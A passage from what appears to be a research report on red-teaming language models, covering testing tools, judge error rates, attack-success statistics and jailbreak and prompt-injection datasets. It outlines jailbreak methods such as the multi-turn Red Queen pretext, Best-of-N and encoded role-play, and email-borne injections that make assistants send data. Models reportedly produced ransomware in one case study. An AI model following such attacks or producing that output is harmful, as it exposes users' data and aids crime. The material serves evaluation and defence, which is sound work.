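Several other open-source tools overlap with PyRIT and Promptfoo. Giskard's *Scan API* describes separate scans for security weaknesses and answer quality, and a bridge for running other companies' scanners from the same program. DeepTeam, like Promptfoo, lets the tester choose kinds of weakness and methods of attack, but in Python. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard differs from the others because much of it checks the software around the model, for example by looking for servers with known security flaws. Inspect leaves nearly everything to the author of the test.

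| Tool | Maintainer | What it tests | Where the tests come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giskard | Giskard, a French company | Chatbots and agents, for security and quality | Ready-made scans, custom suites and third-party scanners |
| DeepTeam | Confident AI, a US company | Applications built on language models | Generated for the weaknesses the tester selects |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | AI servers and agents' tool connections, as well as models' resistance to jailbreaks | Mostly rules for known flaws, plus attack datasets |
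| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Any model or agent for which someone writes a task | Written by the tester or taken from Inspect Evals |
| AVISE | University of Oulu, Finland | Language models at first, with room for other AI systems | Written by researchers on a common template |

Inspect suits the email assistant if the team wants full control over a simulated mailbox. Giskard or DeepTeam would produce a first set of attacks sooner. AI-Infra-Guard complements the other tools because it could find an outdated server that they would not detect.

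AVISE is the newest of the five and comes with a detailed experiment. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) wanted a common structure for security tests, so that one researcher's test would run on another's system. Every test goes through the same four phases of initialisation, execution, evaluation and reporting. A tester can repeat a test as often as the budget allows, and AVISE calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate.

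To demonstrate it, Lempinen and colleagues automated an existing jailbreak called Red Queen. The attacker claims to be worried that someone else is planning a crime and asks for help preventing it. For example, he might pose as a teacher whose students are making fake passports. Over several messages, he steers the model towards describing how the crime works. Lempinen and colleagues selected 25 of these conversations and ran them on nine open-weight models. They ran them once with fixed messages and once with a small language model that adjusted each message after the first to fit the target's last reply.

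When the researchers read all 225 conversations of each kind themselves, they found harmful instructions in 19 of those with fixed messages and 108 of those with adjusted ones. None of the three Llama models failed any of the fixed conversations, but each failed at least 16 of the 25 adjusted ones. If the target's reply isn't what the writer of a fixed script expected, the next message no longer makes sense. A tester who reuses a published multi-turn attack word for word may therefore conclude that a model is safe when the attack failed only because its messages didn't fit the conversation.

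The automatic judge, another copy of the same small model, made this result less clear by wrongly flagging 44 harmless conversations in the fixed version and 12 in the adjusted one. By its count, three of the nine models did better against the adjusted attack than against the fixed one, although all nine did worse by the human count. Small differences between models also mean little with only 25 conversations per model. For example, Ministral 3 14B failed 21 of them by the judge's count, and AVISE gives a 95% interval of 65% to 94% for that failure rate.

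### An agent that assembles the attacks

With all of these tools, someone still has to choose the attacks and interpret the results. In May 2026, Dheekonda, who had earlier co-written the PyRIT paper, and colleagues presented a system that gives most of this work to an AI agent. They complain that testers spend weeks connecting attacks, converters and scorers, and have to start again when the first combination fails.

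In their system, the tester types a request that names a target and a goal. The agent picks one of more than 45 attacks, adds transforms (Dreadnode's word for converters) from a set of more than 450, and chooses from more than 130 scorers. It writes a Python script, runs it and summarises the results. The tester can then ask for a different attack on the same target without repeating the details. A specialist can inspect the script or run it again. The development kit is open source, but using the agent requires access to Dreadnode's commercial platform.

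The case study used Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The tester wrote no code, and the agent worked through 68 goals concerning harmful content and bias. It used TAP, Crescendo and a related method called GAP, which arranges its attempts in a graph instead of a tree. It sent the goals in plain form or with one of four transforms, including Base64 and a role-play. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks with 7,727 attempts. The results included a complete ransomware program and, from a goal sent in plain form, a browser extension that steals passwords.

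Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%, but their results table classifies only 401 of the 674 attacks as jailbreaks, another 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. By that classification, the success rate is 59.5%, or 62.5% with partial successes included. The 85% matches the ratio of the platform's 573 "findings" to the 674 attacks. Of these findings, 421 have a severity of medium or higher, the same as the number of full and partial successes combined. The other 152 have low severity and appear to be refusals that the platform still recorded as findings.

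The rates for individual methods have the same problem. The paper gives 100% for Crescendo and GAP and 96% for TAP. If these were shares of all attacks, the overall rate could not be below 96%. They may be shares of goals for which at least one attack worked, which is a much easier standard to meet. The average number of attempts per goal is more informative. It was 25.4 for TAP, 9.4 for Crescendo and 8.6 for GAP, so TAP was the least efficient of the three on this model.

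The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours also has little evidence behind it. Dheekonda and colleagues measured the three hours but not the weeks, because nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. They acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and that a full assessment would take days. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them. All three authors work for the company that sells the platform, so an independent repetition would be especially useful.

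The evidence for automation itself is stronger. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Two of the study's authors also worked on this system. People who automate may be more skilled or choose different challenges, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

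The case study differs most from the email assistant in its target. Llama Scout had no mailbox, files or tools in this test, and one featured finding was a job advertisement with gendered language, a fault but not a security breach. The catalogue does contain attacks on agents' tools and ways of smuggling out data. In July, Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026) added more than 20 attacks on older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers. A tester could ask the agent to attack a copy of the email assistant, but she would still have to tell the agent which file is private and who may receive it, and give the agent a way to check the outbox.

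## Deciding whether an attack worked and scoring the results

A judge decides whether each attack succeeded, and its mistakes carry over into the attack success rate (ASR). *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that the reported rate for a jailbreak can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Even with a perfect judge, testers can get very different rates from the same results, because some count attempts and others count scenarios.

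### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the reply for a fixed string. This is fast, and the same reply always gets the same verdict. It works well if the string appears only when the attack succeeds, such as a salary planted for the test, but badly if a successful reply could be worded in many ways. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a garak detector that looked for a persona's name followed by a colon. The model adopted the persona but left out the colon, so garak recorded a failed attack. A rule in Giskard treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including one in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content.

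A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. It can recognise wordings that nobody listed in advance, but it often misjudges replies that differ from its training examples. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight judging methods from jailbreak research on one dataset. One fine-tuned classifier caught 85% of the successful jailbreaks (recall), but only 53% of the replies it flagged were real successes (precision). The comparison counted a jailbreak as successful only if the attacked model understood the harmful request and answered it completely, so a classifier that also flags partial answers would lose precision.

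The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. A tester can give it the application's rules in plain words, but it may misapply them. In one case that Brokman and colleagues collected, an attack asked for two answers to the same question, one ordinary and one uninhibited. The target refused in the first and complied in the second. The judge's explanation mentioned the harmful second answer but called the attack a failure because the reply contained a refusal. Tone can also mislead these judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

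A state check examines what the target did rather than what it wrote, for example by reading the outbox or the bank balance after each attempt. This is the best choice for the email attack, but the tester still has to define success correctly. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Agent Security Bench benchmark for counting any use of an attacker's tool as a success, although several of those tools are harmless.

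A definition of success can also be too narrow. Under AgentDojo's strict rule, a harmful action with the wrong details counts as a failed attack, so an agent that tries to pay a thief but gets the account number wrong would pass the test. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports a relaxed success rate for AgentDojo as well as the strict one. In the paper's own benchmark, DirectInject, any working call to the forbidden tool counts as a successful attack, whatever its details.

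Checks of the final state can also miss what the agent did along the way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of agents doing ordinary tasks, in which 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a breach of procedure. In a security test, the same kind of check would miss an agent that made a private file public and later made it private again. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that the checks in seven of them did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task. A tester can catch some of these flaws by running the check on a few recorded runs whose outcome is known.

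### How often judges are wrong

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu made an early comparison of scanners. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with about 5,000 prompts. They then labelled 1,045 responses by hand and compared their labels with the scanners'. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. For one group of its probes on the model Command R, the reported success rate was 23% with a margin of error of 26 points, so the measurement was of little use.

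PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on language models as judges, were the most reliable on average. But on Llama 3, PyRIT's margin of error was close to zero for single-step jailbreaks and 23 points for multi-turn attacks. The team left out responses whose outcome was ambiguous, so all these errors were on clear cases. The figures are for software from the second half of 2024 and can't be used to rank the current versions.

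*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a larger study from March 2026, suggests that newer judges still have serious problems. It tested four open-weight models with five kinds of attack, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. People rated 6,642 replies on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four automatic judges. On average, the judges did little better than chance. One classifier's accuracy on replies to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for a Llama model to 58% for a Gemma model. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

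The judges would have been right far more often on the full set of replies. The researchers only labelled replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals, and they balanced the harmful and harmless replies for the main comparison. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. It is still alarming, because the replies that a judge flags are the ones reported as successful attacks.

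A judge's mistakes also inflate the measured success of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study. With so many replies, the judge is likely to flag at least one harmless reply as harmful, and one flag normally counts as success. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

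A judge can also be designed to avoid false alarms, even if it then misses some successful attacks. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* does this by replacing one open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks for a language model. This tradeoff suits comparing attacks, but a company looking for weaknesses may prefer a judge that flags too many replies, provided that someone reads them. The researchers tested the method only with small judges and small target models.

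### Error rates for garak and PyRIT

Both garak and PyRIT now provide measurements of their own judges, which helps users choose among them. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the developers run detectors on labelled replies and calculate three figures. If TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed successes, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN), and
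F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. garak rates a detector as excellent if its F1 score is above 0.8 and poor if it is 0.4 or below.

Not every detector has such a score. A string detector may get a low F1 even when it works as its author intended, because the labelled set contains successes without the string it looks for. The labels come partly from people and partly from language models, so a detector that makes the same mistakes as those models could get too high a score. If a detector has no measured error rates, garak calculates the confidence interval for the attack success rate as if the detector made no errors, which makes the interval too narrow.

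Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares PyRIT's scorers with human labels. The scorer with the best F1 uses GPT-4o to detect refusals and counts every other reply as a success. It has a recall of 0.96, a precision of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.85. Its precision is lower than its recall, probably because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal, for example if the target misunderstood the request. Another scorer uses GPT-4o to judge whether a statement about the reply is true, and has a precision of 0.89 but a recall of only 0.70.

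A second scorer of this direct type, which uses the same model and temperature, has a recall of 0.55. The difference may come from the wording of its instructions. PyRIT therefore treats a scorer as new, and measures it separately, whenever its model, instructions or temperature change.

Reliability also depends on the subject. Some of PyRIT's scorers rate harm from 0 to 1. A violence scorer based on GPT-4o differed from human ratings by 0.16 on average, while the scorer for software exploits differed by 0.34. A security team that relies on the exploit scorer should check many of its ratings by hand.

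### What judge errors do to a success rate

Suppose a test makes 1,000 attempts on the email assistant and 50 succeed. The judge flags 80% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures. That is 40 of the 50 successes and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 failures, for a total of 87.5. The tester therefore reports a success rate of 8.75% instead of 5%, and 54% of the flagged attempts had failed.

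This judge classifies 94% of the attempts correctly. A judge that called every attempt a failure would classify 95% correctly but would miss every successful attack, so accuracy is a poor measure when successes are rare.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With the judge in the example, a target that resists every attack still gets a success rate of 5%. At a true rate of 20% the two kinds of error cancel out, and above that the judge reports too few successes. False alarms also make defences look less effective. If a defence halves the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only from 8.75% to about 6.9%.

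Precision measured on one set of replies does not carry over to another. The figures for the PyRIT scorer with the highest F1 imply that nearly half of the labelled replies were successes, and that the scorer wrongly flagged about 28% of the others. If only 5% of attacks succeeded and these error rates stayed the same, it would report a success rate of about 32%, and roughly 85% of the successes it reported would be false. The direct scorer, which has a lower F1, would report about 11%. The real rates could be lower, because plain refusals may be easier to recognise than the harmless replies in Microsoft's labelled set. Still, a team that expects few successes should probably choose a scorer by how often it wrongly flags failed attacks rather than by its F1.

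If the tester knows a judge's error rates, she can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here p is the reported rate, q₀ is the share of failures the judge labels correctly, and q₁ is the share of successes it labels correctly. In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%.

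In practice the tester has to estimate q₀ and q₁ by labelling some replies by hand, which adds uncertainty. If she labels 100 successes and 100 failures, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 10%. If she labels 1,000 failures instead of 100, the interval shrinks to roughly 2% to 8%. Most of the labelling effort should go to failures in this case, because most attempts fail and small errors in q₀ have a large effect.

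The correction becomes unstable if the judge is close to guessing, because q₀ + q₁ − 1 is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several targets, because a judge may be better at reading one model's replies than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that each fail half of the time. A judge with 80% accuracy on both could report a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite other researchers who found that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates should therefore be measured separately for each target and each kind of attack.

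### Attempts, scenarios and repeated attempts

The ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The ASR per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose a tester tries 200 attacks in each of ten scenarios, and ten attacks succeed in total. The ASR per attempt is 0.5%, but the ASR per scenario is between 10% and 100%, depending on how many scenarios the successes came from.

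In *AgentDojo* (2024), each scenario pairs one user task with one attacker goal. The benchmark can count a pair as broken if any attack from a set works, which represents an attacker who picks the best method each time. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes this measure from one that allows repeated tries with a single method. Both measures are valid, but testers have to state which one they used.

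Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which this difference decided the result. A method that varies a model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient search described earlier, but it had 392 tries at each request and GCG had one. The researchers also repeated harmful requests 50 times each at a high temperature, without any jailbreak, and got an ASR of 83% on a Llama 2 model. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of sophisticated jailbreaks may come from repetition.

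If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. An attacker who can send 200 emails would therefore probably succeed at least once against a target that resists 99.5% of attempts.

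The calculation is idealised. A real attacker learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, while a company may block the sender after the tenth suspicious message. Attempts can also fail for the same reason. For example, a filter that deletes a certain phrase will delete it in all 200 attempts.

The value of p also differs between scenarios. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula fits repeated attempts on any single prompt but not the average over many prompts. Suppose one of 20 scenarios has a success probability of 10% per attempt and the other 19 have none. The average is still 0.5%, which the formula turns into a 63% success rate after 200 attempts. In fact, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in one scenario and failed in the other 19, so the success rate per scenario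 is 5%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for these differences when they predict the result of a long attack from a short one. They run n attempts on each request and estimate how the success probabilities are distributed. Their main formula is

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^a,

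where a is small if many requests have a success probability close to zero. For example, if 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70% after 1,000. The simple formula, with the same p for every request, would predict more than 99%. In their experiments, 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

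Which attack works best may depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the text of a request worked less often on the first try than a specially trained attacker model did, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. A ranking of attacks or defences therefore applies only to the number of attempts used in the test.

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely that the judge will wrongly flag at least one reply as a success, so a high success rate over many attempts is convincing only if someone has checked the flagged replies or the judge almost never makes this mistake.

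Testers also have to decide how to count attempts that produced no usable result. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, gives an example with six attacks, of which three succeeded, two failed and one ended in an error, perhaps because the target crashed or the attacker model refused to take part. The report leaves out the error and gives a success rate of 60%. Counting it as a failed attack would have given 50%. garak also leaves out replies it can't score. Leaving these attempts out is reasonable, but the number excluded should appear next to the rate, because many errors could mean that few attacks reached the target.

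A jailbreak test also needs to measure how often the target gives harmful answers without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore also sends each request in plain form and reports both rates. The plain rate can also reveal a bad set of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which models complied with 31% to 52% of plain "harmful" requests, some of which only asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

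### Confidence intervals

A success rate from a limited number of attempts is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have shifted it. The usual formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured success rate and n is the number of attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if all 100 attempts fail, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 100 failures don't prove that the target is secure.

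The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate is 0% to 3.7%. An attack with a true success rate of 1% could easily fail all 100 times, but an attacker with many tries would soon succeed. For 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval is 3.8% to 6.5%.

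Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true if a tester repeats the same prompts. A thousand attempts made up of 20 prompts repeated 50 times each give a good estimate for those 20 prompts but a much weaker one for others. The tester should then calculate the interval by treating each prompt and its repetitions as one unit, a method called clustering. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested how models play strategic games, reports that the clustered intervals for individual models were typically about four times as wide as the ordinary ones. The factor will be different in a security test, but the ordinary interval will usually still be too narrow.

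No interval of this kind corrects for weak or outdated attacks or for a badly designed check.

### Why a success rate needs a measure of utility

A defence can lower the attack success rate just by making an agent ignore what it reads, so testers also measure utility. *AgentDojo* defines benign utility as the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack as the share of attack scenarios in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

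Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared several defences for an agent running GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The last defence in the table is their own, a language model that tries to remove planted instructions from everything the agent's tools return.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Injection detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 86% | 67% | 28% |
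| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |

The detector has a much lower ASR than repeating the user's request, but it halves the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes, which few companies would accept. The sanitizer has the best combination of security and utility under attack, although it seems to reduce utility somewhat when there is no attack. Its 0% ASR was measured against AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, so it doesn't show how well the sanitizer would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

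Both the attack success rate (ASR) and utility can affect whether a defence seems worth using. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ASR for fixed attacks on AgentDojo fell from 83% to 42%, and utility under attack rose from 78% to 87%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the ASR fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, while utility dropped from 71% to 62%. A company that uses Haiku would seem to lose a lot of utility for very little extra protection.

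Stronger attacks reverse this conclusion and make the loss of utility look acceptable. The researchers added two automated adaptive attacks and 144 hours of work by human experts, then pooled all the attacks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the worst-case attack success rate on Haiku was 97.6% without the defence and 9.5% with it.

### garak's aggregate score

Managers often want one number for a whole scan, and garak can calculate a Tier-Based Score Aggregate (TBSA). It combines the grades described earlier and uses the same scale, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). garak sorts the probes into tiers by importance and includes only the first two tiers in the TBSA.

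Suppose the results in tier 1 have grades of 5, 4 and 2, and those in tier 2 have grades of 5 and 3. garak calculates the harmonic mean of each tier, which is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

tier 1: 3 / (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/2) = 3.16
tier 2: 2 / (1/5 + 1/3) = 3.75

Tier 1 counts twice as much as tier 2, so the total is (2 × 3.16 + 3.75) / 3 = 3.36, which garak rounds to 3.4.

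The harmonic mean gives low grades more weight than an ordinary average, which would be 3.67 for tier 1. This makes a bad result more visible in a small scan, but less so as the number of results grows. If tier 1 had 49 grades of 5 and a single grade of 1, its harmonic mean would be 4.6. With a perfect tier 2, the overall score would be 4.8, even though the target had received the lowest possible grade on one of the important tests, perhaps for an attack that gets a private file out of the email assistant.

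garak calls relying on the score instead of the full report "a security risk - without exceptions" and recommends it only for people who absolutely must have a single number. The program also prints a checksum with each score. If the checksums of two runs differ, their scores are not comparable.

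## Datasets of attack prompts

Scanners and testing frameworks take much of their material from public datasets. Some contain complete attacks. Others contain only goals, such as a request for a phishing email, and the tester has to supply the attack, for example with GCG or PAIR. Sending these goals to a model as plain requests does not test it against attacks.

### What a record contains

A complete record has the attack text, the attacker's goal, the context in which the model reads the text, and a test of success. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides such records from a contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Each record includes the subject and body of the attacker's email and a level, which identifies the target model, the defence and the way the assistant selects emails. Five yes-or-no fields record whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether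 the email escaped detection, whether the assistant called its sending tool, and whether the recipient and the content were correct. A tester can therefore distinguish an attack that a filter detected from one that the model did not act on.

Many datasets record attack prompts but not the target's replies. One is JailbreakDB, which *SoK* (2025) compiled from earlier jailbreak collections. Its columns give the system prompt, the user prompt, the source, whether the prompt is a jailbreak attempt, and whether it uses a technique such as role-play or encoding. Together with its companion set of over a million harmless prompts, it is useful for training or testing a filter, but a tester can't see from it which attacks worked.

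Researchers write attack prompts themselves, generate them with models, or collect them from games and contests. Generated datasets can be very large. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) applied 912 strategies to 125 requests from two older datasets, producing about 114,000 jailbreaks. The dataset is useful for comparing strategies, but it covers only 125 goals.

### Jailbreak goals: AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench

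AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must make the model print exactly, and 500 harmful instructions, for which any attempt to comply counts as a success. Most chat models of the time already refused these requests in plain form, so the researchers could credit any compliance to the attack. But the instructions are repetitive. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) found that 24 of the 500 concern making a bomb, so being unusually strict or lax on this one topic can shift a model's score by almost five points.

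To get more variety, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 goals, which they call behaviours, for *HarmBench*, using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide. 200 are short requests like AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background document and 110 come with an image. The requests with documents or images call for more specific help than a web search would provide. For example, one gives the model a voter's profile and asks it to write her a personal email containing a false claim about an election.

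HarmBench set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and asked researchers not to tune their methods on the other 410. It compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well everywhere, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Under older scoring rules, success rates could change by up to 30% depending only on how many tokens the target was allowed to write, a setting that earlier papers had not standardised.

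*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller dataset of 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a fake charity's business model is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. A defence that blocks both is only filtering by topic. The project also archives working attack prompts, with the target's reply, the verdict and the number of queries each attack needed.

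The three sets overlap, so good results on all three are not independent evidence. Chao and colleagues took 18 of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours from AdvBench and another 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Researchers still use the older sets. For example, *RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of how further training affects a model's refusals, tested models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

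Current models resist most jailbreaks on goals of this kind. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran its own automated attacks and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The strongest method, a tree search, succeeded on 5.0% of goals for Fable 5, 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1. But on Fable 5.1, the rate was 45.6% for psychological manipulation and near zero for exploit development and ransomware. A short list of goals with few cases of manipulation could miss this weakness.

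### Written injections: BIPIA, Open-Prompt-Injection and CyberSecEval

BIPIA, which researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere introduced in 2023, was an early test of indirect injection. It inserts an instruction into an email, web page, table or similar text and gives the model an ordinary task that involves reading that text. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that it has about 35,000 cases but only 50 underlying attack templates. The cases otherwise differ in the surrounding text and the position of the attack.

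Templates of this kind are now too easy for strong models. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an attack success rate of at most 0.2% against GPT-5 on several template-based benchmarks for agents. BIPIA remains useful for testing filters, because a filter can miss attacks that the model behind it would ignore. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran Meta's filter Prompt Guard 2 on 30 BIPIA attacks per category. The filter missed 3 of the misinformation attacks, 10 of the fraud attacks and 25 of the language translation attacks. An average over all categories would therefore depend heavily on how many attacks from each category the tester included.

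Open-Prompt-Injection, also from 2023, pairs ordinary tasks instead of using harmful goals. A model might have to decide whether a message is spam, while text planted in the message tells it to judge the sentiment of another sentence. Both tasks have known answers, so a program can measure whether the attack worked and whether the model still did its original task. The attacks use a handful of templates, such as one that falsely states that the first task is finished. This makes the set good for controlled comparisons of defences, but it can't show whether a model would follow an instruction to do something harmful.

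Meta's CyberSecEval is a larger suite that also covers insecure code and assistance with hacking. Its second edition (2024) added 251 prompt injection tests. Each test has a system prompt with a rule or secret, an input containing the attack, and a question for the judge, such as whether the reply reveals the secret. Attacks succeeded in 26% to 41% of the tests, depending on the model. Those models are long out of date, but attaching a question to each test is still a good way to score many kinds of attack with one judge. Meta later added injections hidden in images.

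### Attacks collected from players

Players and contestants can adapt their prompts to a live target's responses, which the author of a fixed template can't do. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) presented the first very large collection, with over 600,000 prompts written by more than 2,800 people for ten challenges. In each challenge, the player's text went into the prompt of an application such as a translator, and the player had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Players chose between GPT-3, ChatGPT and the open model FlanT5-XXL. Shorter prompts earned more points, and success against ChatGPT counted double.

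The organisers had written the applications' prompts using the best advice of the time and thought they were robust. Players solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

The HackAPrompt dataset contains 560,161 prompts that people tried out on the website, of which 7.7% succeeded, and 41,596 that they submitted for points, of which 83.2% succeeded. The first group includes rough drafts and the second consists mostly of prompts that players had already seen work, so neither success rate measures how vulnerable the models were.

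*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected attacks through a game. Each player protected a virtual bank account by writing instructions for GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply "access granted" only to someone with the right code. Other players tried to get in without the code, and those who succeeded took part of the account's money. The first release has 126,808 attacks, of which 69,906 are distinct, and 46,457 defences.

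The main finding was that attacks spread, because players could read the attacks made against them and combine the useful parts. A role-play in which the model was a sentient door became popular, and later so did a rare word that GPT-3.5 could not repeat. Toyer and colleagues also made two smaller benchmarks, one with 775 cases of overriding the defence and one with 569 cases of extracting the code. Both check that the model still accepts the correct code, so a model can't do well by refusing everyone.

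Gandalf, the security company Lakera's password game, has received more than 40 million prompts and password guesses. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, released a dataset of 279,675 prompts that 15,448 users wrote during about five weeks in 2024. The team assigned each player a model and an application at random and shuffled the order of three of the defences, so better players could not skew comparisons by choosing particular conditions. Whether an attack succeeded is also hard to dispute, because a player has to enter the password to win.

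Players found narrow applications harder to attack. On GPT-3.5, they solved an average of 1.95 levels against a general chatbot and 1.27 against one that only summarised text. When players' final prompts were resubmitted to three defences, all three blocked the same prompt in only 14.5% of cases, so a combination caught more than any single defence. Models with a defensive system prompt also gave shorter answers to ordinary questions, even when nothing was blocked.

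Lakera later built a similar game around agents. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, recruited 947 users to attack ten simulated applications, each with several levels of defence. Players had to score above 75 out of 100 to pass a level. They wrote 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful attacks on the seven models used in the game and kept the best 210 for a benchmark called b3. Each test in b3 freezes one step of an agent's work and examines only the model's next output, so comparing many models takes little compute.

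Among 34 models, reasoning before answering usually improved security, and size made no consistent difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most secure. Players had attacked seven other models, so the attacks were not adapted to these two, and newer models in general probably rank higher than they should. Comparisons between models released after the game are fairer. GPT-5.1, for example, ranked eighth even though it was one of the two most capable models tested.

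LLMail-Inject most closely matches the email attack used as an example throughout this report. It comes from a contest in which contestants wrote emails to attack an assistant. A simulated user asked the assistant for a summary or about a topic, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. In the hardest version, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email. Contestants knew which defences were active and which steps of their attack had worked, but they couldn't see the assistant's reply. Across two phases in 2024 and 2025, 839 contestants made 461,640 submissions, with 208,095 distinct texts.

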